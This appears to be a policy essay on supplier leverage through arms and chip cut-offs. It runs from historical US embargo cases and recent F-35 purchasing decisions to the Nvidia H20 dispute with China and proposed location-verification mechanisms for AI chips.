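| Turkey, from 2019 | No Russian S-400 missiles | F-35s and work on making them | Took the missiles but left them inactive | Partly |
| Saudi Arabia, 2015–22 | Restraint in Yemen | Some munitions and air refuelling, but not maintenance | Fought on | Not through the cut-offs |
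| Ukraine, March 2025 | Agreement to a ceasefire proposal | Military aid and intelligence | Accepted within about a week | Yes, though Russia did not accept |

The last column shows whether the buyer did what Washington asked, not whether the cut-off was the reason. In several cases the evidence points to other causes as well.

### Cyprus and Pakistan's bomb

Turkey sent troops to Cyprus in July 1974, after the Greek military government sponsored a coup there. The US Congress debated an embargo for six months and imposed it in February 1975, against the wishes of the executive branch.

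Turkey looked vulnerable to an arms cutoff. An intelligence memorandum written that month, the State Department's *Turkey After the US Arms Cutoff*, estimated that the United States had supplied over 90 percent of Turkey's military equipment. It predicted that the air force would be seriously affected in about three months, and Turkish officers reportedly thought that their forces would run short after seven to ten days of fighting with Greece. Other NATO countries could not fill the gap, partly because much of their equipment was American too. West Germany needed US permission to pass on its M-48 tanks, and many of the spare parts that Turkey wanted were made under American licences.

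*The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978* (Durmaz, 2014) reports that the embargo left half of Turkey's military aircraft out of use within a couple of months for lack of parts. But the memorandum had also correctly predicted that Turkey would not soon soften its position on Cyprus and would retaliate against American facilities. Turkey ended its military arrangements with the United States and halted activity at most of the 26 bases with American staff, according to *Turkey and US Security Between NATO and the Islamic World*. Congress relaxed the embargo slightly in October 1975 and ended it in 1978. In 2020 Turkey still had nearly 40,000 troops in northern Cyprus, according to FDD (2020), a Washington research institute that is critical of Ankara.

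The threat failed before the embargo began because Turkish leaders did not believe it. They had expected someone in Washington to find a way round the cut-off, and according to the memorandum there was no sign that they had made contingency plans. Once the embargo was in force, Turkey could no longer doubt the threat, but it still refused to withdraw. Its shortage of parts would have been disastrous only in a war with Greece. Withdrawing under pressure would have meant abandoning the Turkish Cypriots, and Ankara was determined to show that outsiders could not coerce it. Turkey could also use the bases to make the embargo more damaging to the United States.

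The shortage may have affected a smaller question, Turkey's dispute with Greece over the Aegean seabed. Around this time Turkey responded favourably to a Greek proposal to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. According to the memorandum, it may have done so partly to avoid a long war without spare parts.

Pakistan's case is similar, but Pakistan had even more to lose by conceding. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid and arms sales only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents certified this while the United States needed Pakistan as a route to the Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet army. In October 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, President George H. W. Bush did not. Pakistan lost its aid, and 28 F-16s it had ordered stayed in the United States.

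Pakistan kept its nuclear programme and tested weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India. Years of certificates had given Pakistani leaders reason to doubt the threat, but a more credible one would probably have failed too, because they considered the weapons necessary for survival against a larger neighbour. Pakistan's imports from China also rose noticeably when the United States suspended supplies, according to the Stimson Center. Chinese weapons were mostly less advanced during the Cold War, so they replaced only part of what Pakistan had lost.

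Pakistan did make concessions on its F-16s, which it valued for their quality and as a symbol of its standing. The Stimson Center describes these concessions as notable but tactically narrow, and says Pakistan made them to keep the jets supplied. For example, when Pakistan ordered new F-16s in 2006, it accepted continuous American monitoring of them. American influence over the aircraft did not extend to Pakistan's nuclear programme.

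### Indonesia and Ukraine: concessions within days

Indonesia gave way much faster. East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted for independence on 30 August 1999, and militias backed by the Indonesian army began killing people and burning towns. In the second week of September, President Bill Clinton suspended military ties and arms sales. On 12 September, President B. J. Habibie agreed to admit an international peacekeeping force.

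An air force does not run out of spare parts in a few days, so Indonesia was responding to what might follow rather than to a loss of equipment. The arms cut-off was probably a minor part of that concern. The country was recovering from a financial crisis and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and both had signalled that the money was in doubt. Habibie had also offered the referendum himself, so accepting its result was easier for him than it would have been for the army.

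Washington then kept restrictions in place to press Indonesia to punish those responsible for the violence. This time the arms cut-off lasted for years, and Indonesian aircraft suffered from the lack of American parts. Indonesian courts still eventually cleared every official and militia leader whom the special tribunal had tried. The army had more to lose from prosecutions, which threatened its own leaders and its place in the state, than from a shortage of parts for transport aircraft. The United States restored normal military ties in November 2005, when it wanted Indonesian help against terrorism.

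Ukraine in March 2025 is the most recent case and the one in which the buyer had the most to lose. The United States paused military aid on 3 March, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House, and paused intelligence sharing soon afterwards. On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire on condition that Russia did the same. The United States immediately restored aid and intelligence sharing. Russia did not agree to the full ceasefire.

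Three features of the case favoured Washington. Ukraine was at war, so every day without support led to more deaths. It could fight for some time with the weapons it had in stock, but intelligence on enemy movements goes out of date within hours, so it could last almost no time without new intelligence. And Washington had already withheld support, which removed any doubt about whether it would.

Kyiv also conceded little. It dropped its insistence on security guarantees before a ceasefire, which was a real change of position, but it surrendered no territory, and its agreement was binding only if Moscow agreed too. European governments were urging Zelensky to repair relations with Trump, and accepting the proposal put the pressure on Russia. The pause therefore probably hastened the decision, but it is less certain that Kyiv would have refused without it. The 2025 pause had not settled the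 larger questions, and Washington was still pressing Ukraine for concessions in peace talks in the autumn of 2026, when the Starshield speed cap appeared.

### Missiles that Turkey bought and left inactive

The United States warned Turkey that it would lose the F-35 if it bought S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. Turkey took delivery in July 2019, and Washington removed it from the F-35 programme the same month. The Turkish air force never received jets it had paid for, and the Turkish companies that made parts for the F-35 lost the work. Washington went ahead even though the Pentagon estimated at the time that moving that production elsewhere would cost it $500 million to $600 million.

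The threat did not stop Turkey from buying the missiles, but it may have had more influence on what Turkey did next. The Stimson Center reports that Turkey did not activate them because it feared further sanctions and losing the chance to buy other Western aircraft. Turkey also did not turn quickly to Russian or Chinese fighters, and many observers saw its talk of buying Russian Su-35s as a bargaining tactic. Turkey is the largest foreign operator of the F-16, so changing suppliers would have meant rebuilding its maintenance and logistics. It asked the United States for new F-16s instead.

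Turkey also had leverage, because every NATO member had to approve Sweden's application to join. Both President Erdoğan and members of the US Congress linked Turkey's approval to the F-16 sale. Turkey ratified Sweden's membership in January 2024, and within days the US government notified Congress of an F-16 deal worth $23 billion. Both sides got something, so this is better described as a bargain than as one-sided pressure.

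Turkey remained outside the F-35 programme at the end of 2025. TWZ reported in March of that year that it was still negotiating its return while developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. An American law passed in 2019 bars the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400. Keeping the missiles in storage may have been enough to avoid further penalties, but it did not reverse Turkey's exclusion from the programme. A seller that wants full compliance has to offer the buyer a way back. Congress has made giving up the S-400 a condition of receiving the F-35, and Turkey has so far declined to meet it.

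### A cut-off that Washington never completed

Saudi Arabia began its war against the Houthi movement in Yemen in March 2015, using American and British aircraft. On paper, the United States and Britain had strong leverage over it. Saudi Arabia was the largest recipient of American weapons after 2009, according to the Cato Institute, and critics of the war argued that its air force could not have kept flying for long without American and British technicians and parts.

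Washington used this power only in limited ways. In December 2016 the Obama administration blocked a sale of guided munitions because of civilian deaths, and the Trump administration revived it the next year. American tankers stopped refuelling coalition aircraft in November 2018. In February 2021 President Joe Biden ended support for "offensive operations", but maintenance of Saudi aircraft continued. The fighting declined after the United Nations arranged a truce in April 2022. By then the war was at a stalemate and Houthi missiles and drones were hitting Saudi territory, which is a simpler explanation for the truce than the loss of some munitions.

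Spindel argues that American interests in Saudi Arabia constrained Washington's response to the war, even after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Saudi officials added to this constraint by discussing the purchase of S-400s from Russia, which one of them explained as a reaction to American neglect. Washington's condition was not met. Nobody tried a full withdrawal of maintenance, so the case does not show what effect that would have had.

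### Why the visible cases mislead

Some of the most effective uses of supplier power would leave no public trace. A government that knows its supplier would object to a plan may drop it before the supplier says anything. Sellers also prefer to warn buyers privately, and usually turn to public threats and cut-offs only when quieter means have failed. Publicly reported cases therefore involve an unusually high proportion of buyers with strong reasons not to concede.

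A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 buyers each consider a policy that the seller dislikes. Sixty drop the idea unprompted. The seller privately warns the other 40, and 25 give way. It publicly cuts off the remaining 15, and three concede. Counting only the public cases gives a success rate of 20 percent, although 88 of the 100 policies never went ahead.

Historians sometimes find such cases in the archives. In the mid-1970s South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for weapons. American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger the two countries' whole relationship, and South Korea cancelled it in January 1976. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that much successful economic coercion ends with threats, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out many of the successes.

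However, this argument is easy to abuse because people can use it to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of hidden power. Many of the 60 buyers in the example might have dropped their plans because of cost, domestic opposition or a shared view of the problem. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if 50 of the 60 would have dropped their plans anyway, the seller's power explains 38 changes of policy among 50 buyers, not 88 among 100.

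The archives also show suppliers failing in private to influence buyers. Internal memos, not public at the time, show that Taiwan obtained more weapons from a government that wanted to supply fewer. If buyers usually complied in secret, historians working with declassified papers should find many more cases like South Korea's than like Taiwan's. They have not yet made a systematic count.

Visible cases can also make cut-offs look more effective than they were. When a buyer changes its policy soon after a cut-off, observers tend to credit the cut-off, and the officials who ordered it have reason to agree. Indonesia's acceptance of peacekeepers would look like a success for an arms embargo to anyone who did not know about the loans.

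The statistical studies correct for only part of this. Sislin's 191 cases are attempts at influence, so they exclude buyers that complied before anyone tried to influence them. Sullivan and her colleagues used Heckman models to account for Washington's choice of whom to aid, which is a different problem. A better test would compare buyers' policies before and after their dependence changed for reasons unrelated to their politics, such as the closure of a factory abroad.

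### Influence over a weapon and influence over a policy

Buyers in these cases conceded more on how they used or guarded particular equipment than on territory, national survival or the position of their own leaders. Pakistan accepted monitors for its F-16s but kept its nuclear weapons, and Turkey left its S-400s inactive but kept its troops in Cyprus. Ukraine received American ATACMS missiles in October 2023 but did not fire them into Russia until Washington gave permission in November 2024, even though the restriction hampered its defence.

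The two conditions explain the pattern. Giving up one use of one weapon is usually easier for the buyer than changing a national policy. The seller can also respond in proportion by withholding further deliveries of the same missile, a more believable threat than a general embargo because it would do the seller much less harm. A missile strike on Russian territory is public, so the seller can learn of it without inspectors. Influence over use is also weaker where misuse is hard to see or the seller has a record of tolerating it.

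A seller can stop a use of its equipment directly, without persuading the buyer to give it up. When SpaceX capped the speed of Starshield terminals, interceptor crews lost a capability regardless of what their government decided. Washington's main stated concern about Turkey's place in the F-35 programme was that a Russian radar might collect data on the jet. Removing Turkey kept the jet away from that radar, even though Ankara kept the Russian missiles. American controls on chipmaking tools for China also aim mainly to deny a capability, so they can succeed without any concession from Beijing. A seller that wants only denial must be able to stop the equipment and willing to accept the consequences, but how much the buyer would lose by conceding does not matter.

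Dependence may also change a buyer's policies more slowly than a threat would. Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, distinguishes three kinds of power. Roughly, bargaining power lets a supplier win a particular concession, structural power shapes the buyer's options, and hegemonic power shapes what the buyer's officials want. Most of the evidence on cut-offs concerns bargaining power, which is the easiest to observe.

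Turkey offers some evidence of the structural kind. According to the Stimson Center, when Turkey could not buy from the United States, it turned overwhelmingly to other NATO countries because it had built its doctrine, bases and repair shops around NATO equipment. Several of those countries suspended sales after Turkey's 2019 operations in northern Syria, which narrowed its options further. Decades of dependence appear to have influenced where Turkey buys weapons, but they did not stop it from fighting Kurdish groups that Washington was supporting or from deepening its ties with Moscow.

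## How buyers have responded to dependence

A buyer that fears a cut-off can act in advance to reduce its own loss or to make a cut-off more damaging to the seller. Governments have five main ways of doing this.

- *Buying from several sellers* limits what any one of them can stop, but the buyer pays for two sets of spares, workshops and training.
- *Building at home* removes the foreign seller, at the price of high development costs and years of waiting.
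- *Stockpiling* lengthens endurance but ties up money.
- *Winning terms for independent operation*, such as the right to do major repairs or load one's own software, attacks the dependence directly. The seller may refuse, or agree only for a favoured customer, as the United States did with Israel's F-35s.
- *Joining production* makes the seller depend on the buyer's factories, but those factories then have a customer they can lose.

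A second supplier reduces dependence less if both suppliers rely on parts from the same country. Canada is considering the Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab, as a partial substitute for the F-35. The Gripen's engine and data-link terminals are American and fall under US export controls, according to VPK.name's *Канада рассматривает возможность закупки до 60 истребителей Gripen E* (2026). In May 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported one possible mix of about 30 F-35s and 60 Gripens. If Washington withdrew support only for the F-35, about two-thirds of that fleet would be unaffected, but if it also withheld Gripen engine parts, the whole fleet would eventually be affected.

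The second response is slow, as Europe's recent fighter projects show. Germany, France and Spain were developing a joint fighter as part of the Future Combat Air System, which Airbus expected to reach full capability around 2040. Germany and France gave up on the fighter in June 2026 after months of conflict between the main manufacturers, Dassault and Airbus, according to Space War's *Spanish firms ready to build new fighter jet after failed project*. Britain, Italy and Japan hope to deliver a rival aircraft in 2035. Italian parliamentary documents put the cost of its first phases at €18.6 billion, OKdiario's *España encadena tropiezos en sus nuevos cazas* reports. Even if that project stays on schedule, a government that wants a new European design has to wait about nine years.

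F-35 operators can hardly stockpile parts, because the US government owns any that are not installed on an aircraft, but they have had some success in negotiating terms. In 2018 or earlier, at least two partner countries threatened to leave the programme or stop sending it data, because the logistics system ALIS could reveal when and where their jets flew. *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019) cites Pentagon documents for this, though the head of the programme said that no partner had ever told him so. In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin $26 million to develop a system that lets partners control their own data more tightly, and some were using it by mid-2019. It does not give them control over the parts and mission data they receive.

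BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, and the United States depend on each other. BAE makes the rear fuselage of every F-35, so Lockheed Martin needs it. But BAE also earns more than 40 percent of its revenue in the United States, compared with about a quarter in Britain, according to its annual report for 2024. Its American factories belong to a subsidiary whose security agreement with the US government limits the parent company's control, so London could not easily order them to stop work, while Washington could place fewer orders. Joining production has therefore given Britain some protection, but it has also given the United States another way to hurt it, as it hurt Turkey when Turkish parts makers lost their F-35 contracts.

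### Six fighter buyers since March 2025

The kill-switch claim and the American pause in aid to Ukraine prompted several governments to say they were rethinking the F-35. This is how six of them had acted by the end of November 2026.

| Buyer | F-35s before March 2025 | Change since | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 88 planned, 16 of them under contract | Remaining 72 under review | Dependence and the trade war; later jobs |
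| Denmark | 27 ordered | 16 more ordered | Deterrence and national defence |
| Germany | 35 ordered | None; more under discussion | Lack of time to develop its own |
| Portugal | None | None; no tender yet | Predictability of allies |
| Spain | None; a likely buyer for its navy | Plan suspended | European industry and autonomy |
| Switzerland | 36 agreed | Cut to about 30 | Price |

### Denmark and Germany

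Denmark had more reason to worry than any other European buyer, because President Trump wanted control of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. In October the government decided to buy 16 more of the jets for 29 billion kroner (about €3.9 billion). Unidentified drones had just forced several Danish airports to close, and the chief of defence said the jets would strengthen Denmark's combat power and NATO's deterrence, according to Euronews' *صفقة لتعزيز الدفاعات الجوية الدنماركية* (2025).

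Denmark and the United States completed the contract for 16 more F-35As on 21 April 2026, according to a Pentagon report cited in Ekonomim's *Danimarka 16 yeni F-35A için süreci tamamladı! Filo 43 uçağa çıkacak*. Their dispute over Greenland was still unresolved. Denmark's parliament did not ratify a security agreement with the United States, which it hoped would end the dispute, until 19 November (Jacobsen and Little (2026), *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*). By then Denmark had retired its F-16s and relied on the F-35. A second type of fighter would have needed its own training and workshops, a heavy burden for an air force of about 40 jets.

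Germany ordered its 35 F-35s mainly so it could keep carrying American nuclear bombs under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. The jet adds little to Germany's dependence on the United States for that mission, since Washington could already end it by withholding the bombs.

The contract is still one-sided, according to ZDFheute's *US-Rüstungsdeals*, which draws on confidential documents read by reporters from the broadcaster ZDF and the newspaper Die Zeit. The United States set the terms and would not negotiate them. Germany has to bear any price increases, accept delays, go without a warranty and keep disputes out of court. Washington can also stop the sale in the national interest, a right the ministry called customary. Germany has nevertheless signed 106 contracts of this kind since 2022, worth about €30 billion in total. It signed about 30 of them with the Trump administration.

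Lieutenant General Holger Neumann, the head of the German air force, defended buying American in a July 2026 interview with Politico, which the Russian state outlet ИноСМИ published in translation as *"Времени нет". Глава люфтваффе бьет в набат* (2026). He argued that if the air force has to be ready for a Russian attack as soon as possible, it must take what is on the market, even if that does not meet every German requirement. He wanted Europe to develop its own aircraft eventually, but did not expect a new partnership or an existing project to give Germany a fighter by 2035. From that year on, he said, every new aircraft should be at least fifth-generation, which in practice means stealthy. Germany's last batch of Eurofighters, a European jet of an older generation, is due between 2031 and 2034.

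Neumann added that the air force wanted more F-35s but that the ministry had not made a decision. Politico had earlier reported that the government had set aside more than €2 billion for 15 of them. His case is strong if the danger is imminent, because a jet that Washington might stop supporting is more useful in 2030 than one that does not exist. It gives little guidance on what Germany should do if the threat comes from Washington itself. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, took delivery of the first jet in Texas on 18 September and rejected concerns that the purchase made Germany dependent on the United States, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026).

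### Canada and Portugal

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of the F-35 purchase in March 2025, while Trump was imposing tariffs and talking about making Canada the 51st state. Officials expected to finish it that autumn. On 29 October 2026, days after Canada received its first two jets, the defence minister, David McGuinty, said the government would take all the time it needed (CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026)).

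Canada's F-35 review began over dependence on the American defence industry, but the reasons given have since changed. By November 2025 the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, was saying that Canada "didn't get enough" industrial benefits from the F-35 and needed more jobs from it, while Saab was promising about 10,000 jobs if it built Gripens in Canada (CityNews' *Joly says Canada ‘didn’t get enough’ benefits out of F-35 procurement deal* (2025)). Cost has also become an argument. The estimate for buying the jets has risen from C$19 billion to C$27.7 billion, and El Español's *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin* (2026) adds at least C$5.5 billion for infrastructure and weapons.

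Canada's air force wants the F-35. Documents that Radio-Canada obtained show that the F-35 scored 57.1 out of 60 in the ministry's evaluation, against 19.8 for the Gripen, according to Dnes.bg's *Военни разходи*. The same article suggests that Ottawa is reluctant to make a large cut, because it has paid for parts for 14 jets beyond the first 16. Those payments are compatible with a large cut as well as with none, since they bring the total to 30, the number of F-35s in the mixed fleet that La Presse described.

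Canada has moved faster where it had good alternatives. In March 2025 it chose an Australian early-warning radar worth C$6 billion over an American one, as Dazio and Copp reported. In May 2026 it picked Saab's radar aircraft, built on a Canadian business jet with 20 percent American content, over two American offers. Carney has said no more than 70 cents of each dollar of military capital spending will go to the United States (WTOP, *Carney says Canada will buy European surveillance planes over two American options*, 2026).

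Portugal had no order to cancel when its defence minister, Nuno Melo, told the newspaper Público in March 2025 that the choice of a successor to the F-16 could not ignore geopolitics, and that the predictability of allies was a greater good (ECO's *O que já se sabe sobre a compra de caças*). His quoted words call only for a rethink, though some later accounts say he ruled out the F-35. The next month, the head of the air force said it still wanted the jet. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Paulo Rangel, said alongside the US secretary of state that Portugal was "seriously considering" the American offer along with others (Cyprus Mail's *Portugal seriously considers US F-35 jets along with other options* (2026)).

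Portugal's delay in choosing a new fighter has brought it better offers. Saab has hired a Portuguese company to make Gripen components, Dassault has signed an industrial agreement, and Lockheed Martin is preparing work for local firms, all before Portugal has opened a tender (Defence24's *Portugal's fighter jet competition intensifies*). A buyer can sincerely doubt a supplier and also voice those doubts publicly to get better terms.

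### Spain and Switzerland

Spain went furthest, suspending its plans to buy the F-35 in 2025. A defence ministry spokesman said the options were the Eurofighter and FCAS. The government wanted to support European industry and depend less on the United States. The defence minister, Margarita Robles, later said the decision was not final and the F-35 was not a "priority" (Mediafax's *Trump interzice vânzarea de avioane de vânătoare către Spania*). Washington has not confirmed reports that it has since vetoed a sale to Spain.

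FCAS then lost its fighter. The navy's 11 Harriers are nearing the end of their service lives, and the F-35B is the only jet on the market that can replace them on Spain's one aircraft-carrying ship. Spain is negotiating for retired American Harriers to strip for parts. It is also keeping more than 60 F-18s flying until as late as 2040, which the government admits will make maintenance slower, costlier and more complex. In the short run, Spain now needs American parts for longer because of a decision meant to reduce its dependence on the United States.

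Switzerland reduced its F-35 order because of cost rather than dependence. In March 2026 the government said it would buy about 30 jets instead of 36, because prices had risen and voters had approved a limit of 6 billion francs in 2020. Keeping all 36 would have cost 1.1 billion francs more. The government asked parliament for 394 million francs (Anews' *Switzerland to reduce planned F-35A fighter jet purchase* (2026)). In September a parliamentary inquiry found that the fixed price the government had relied on never existed, according to Swissinfo's *F-35 jets* (2026). The National Council, the larger chamber, still refused to halt the purchase.

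Late delivery affected Swiss policy more than the kill-switch claim did. Washington gave Ukraine priority for Patriot air defence systems, and this may delay Switzerland's five units by four to five years. The Swiss kept the order but began looking for a second system, preferably a European one.

### Declared worry compared with signed orders

Firm decisions in these six countries since March 2025 have added 16 F-35s and removed about six, a net gain of about ten. No government has cancelled a signed contract because it feared a cut-off. If Canada dropped its remaining 72 F-35s, the total would become a net loss of about 62. The total also leaves out the purchase that Spain might otherwise have made. The six countries are not a fair sample of buyers, because they were chosen for their prominent debates.

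Worry about dependence has mostly affected purchases that buyers had not yet committed to. Denmark and Germany had already committed to the F-35 and stayed with it, while Spain had signed nothing and could walk away at no immediate cost. Canada's government has not decided which fighters to buy, but it chose non-American radars within months.

### China and the H20

China's response to suspected controls in AI chips looks much stronger, but American export limits were reducing the same sales. To stay within those limits, the American company Nvidia designed a weakened chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales. In mid-July Nvidia said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted.

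On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence. The lawmakers had in fact proposed requiring location tracking, which suggests that the chips did not already have it.

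Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Reber's argument, like Pistorius's case against a kill switch in the F-35, is about motive, and nobody has published an independent inspection of the H20.

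In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Security was probably only one motive, as Beijing also wants its companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. The Financial Times also reported that officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

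Nvidia's quarterly results help to separate the two governments' effects.

| Quarter ending | Main obstacle | H20 sales |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US licence rule, in force for the last few weeks | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | US licence rule | None to customers in China |
| October 2025 | Chinese guidance against buying; some US licences granted | About $50 million |

Nvidia estimated that the American rule would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the July quarter. It said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased, but it sold almost none. That shortfall is a rough ceiling on what the Chinese guidance cost it in those three months, because slow licensing and an unsettled American demand for 15 percent of the revenue also contributed. Nvidia also had reason to make the lost sales look large, since it wanted both governments to relent.

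On these figures, the American rule hurt sales more at first, and Chinese policy then kept them from recovering. Washington had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, so Beijing was refusing a weakened product that Chinese chips could partly replace, and it lost little by refusing it.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing hesitated, but Reuters reported in January 2026 that it had given some large companies conditional approval to buy. Few sales seem to have followed. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was still near zero in August 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It is unclear from that figure alone which government was responsible.

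Chinese companies meanwhile kept using Nvidia's chips. The Standard reports that some rent them in data centres abroad, and that Chinese buyers have repeatedly found ways around the export limits. A company that rents computing power in Malaysia is more exposed to a cut-off than one that owns an H20, because it loses access as soon as the provider closes its account. Companies that rent anyway appear to worry more about falling behind than about a remote shut-off.

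### What suspicion does to demand

A buyer's choice depends on how much better the seller's product is than the next best one. Call that advantage V, after allowing for price. The buyer should look elsewhere if V is smaller than the expected loss from a cut-off, which is p·L in the earlier condition:

p·L > V

In the earlier example, a cut-off would lose the buyer 240 units. If the chance of a cut-off is 5 percent, the expected loss from dependence is 12 units, so the buyer should accept an alternative that is up to 12 units worse, but no worse than that. Suspicion raises p, the chance of a cut-off, so it changes the choice only where V is already small.

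That was the case with the radar aircraft in Canada, and with the H20 in China once Beijing counted the growth of its own chip industry as a benefit. V is very large for a navy that needs a jet able to land vertically. Spain still chose not to buy the jet, and will probably be without carrier aircraft for some years. A lack of alternatives therefore does not force a government to buy, but refusing means going without the equipment, and governments that expect to need it soon, such as Denmark and Germany, have not been willing to do that.

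Concern about dependence also varies with who decides on the purchase. Most Chinese companies compare a chip with its rivals and care little about a shut-off that might come in a war, but their government can forbid the purchase without bearing the commercial cost. Air forces likewise value an aircraft's performance more than ministers do, which helps explain why the generals in Canada and Portugal defended the F-35 while politicians doubted it. A seller estimating how much business it will lose to buyers' suspicion therefore has to consider who approves the purchase.

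## What carries over to AI chips under an international agreement

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI chip contains a remote shut-off. Several proposals call for openly building one, and some of their supporters want governments to use it to enforce an international agreement limiting how states train or use advanced AI. A state that broke the limits or left the agreement could lose the use of its chips. Experience with fighters, lithography machines and arms sales is only a partial guide to whether this would work, because AI chips don't depend on their suppliers in the same ways.

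### What suppliers control now

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, signs the firmware for its data-centre models. According to the H100 product brief, cited in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie 2024), the chip checks this signature before it starts and can reject out-of-date versions, so an owner cannot substitute other firmware without breaking this protection. Nvidia could use an update to impose a limit, as it did in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. But an owner who distrusts an update can decline to install it, so Nvidia could impose limits this way mainly on chips it has yet to sell.

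Governments have firmer control over new supply. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, Eastland reports.

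Rented computing is easier to cut off, and Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud providers already suspend customers' accounts widely. But a suspended customer can move to a provider in another jurisdiction, and suspending accounts doesn't affect companies that own their chips. The November rule also extends US control over rented computing, because a data-centre operator may need a licence before using chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

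Nvidia also introduced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install it to check the health, integrity and location of their chips. It was voluntary at first, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia then reportedly began requiring cloud providers in the region to use it if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips.

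On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. It would verify which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia would also inspect some sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia has announced no penalty for refusing (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while the largest data centres under construction in 2025 were each designed to hold hundreds of thousands.

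The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how a supplier can stop sales when this monitoring is obstructed. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia could refuse to sell it more chips, but nothing on the public record suggests that Nvidia could disable those Megaspeed already had.

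### The Chip Security Act and location verification

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced chips. As of 4 December 2026, its inclusion in the annual defence bill had been agreed, like that of the MATCH Act, but neither was yet law. Eastland's sources said the chip measures had changed little in the negotiations.

The best available source for the bill's details is the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes it at length, though she says she has no legal training. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. The department would have two years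 to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so the strictest rules might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman objects that an owner can prepare for a "periodic" audit by moving chips, and argues for surprise inspections.

The bill would help officials find chips, but not disable the ones that smugglers had diverted, as Infobae notes.

The technique that would be hardest to evade is *location verification* by timing signals. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how it would work:

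1. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet.
2. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Software converts the delay into a distance and combines the results from several servers to estimate where the chip is.

Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose signal takes t seconds to make the round trip to a server must lie within c·t/2 of it, where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds would put the chip within 300 kilometres, which rules out China. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away, and a regulator can treat that as a failed check. However, an owner who copied the chip's key into another device could defeat the check by leaving that device in Singapore and moving the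 chip anywhere.

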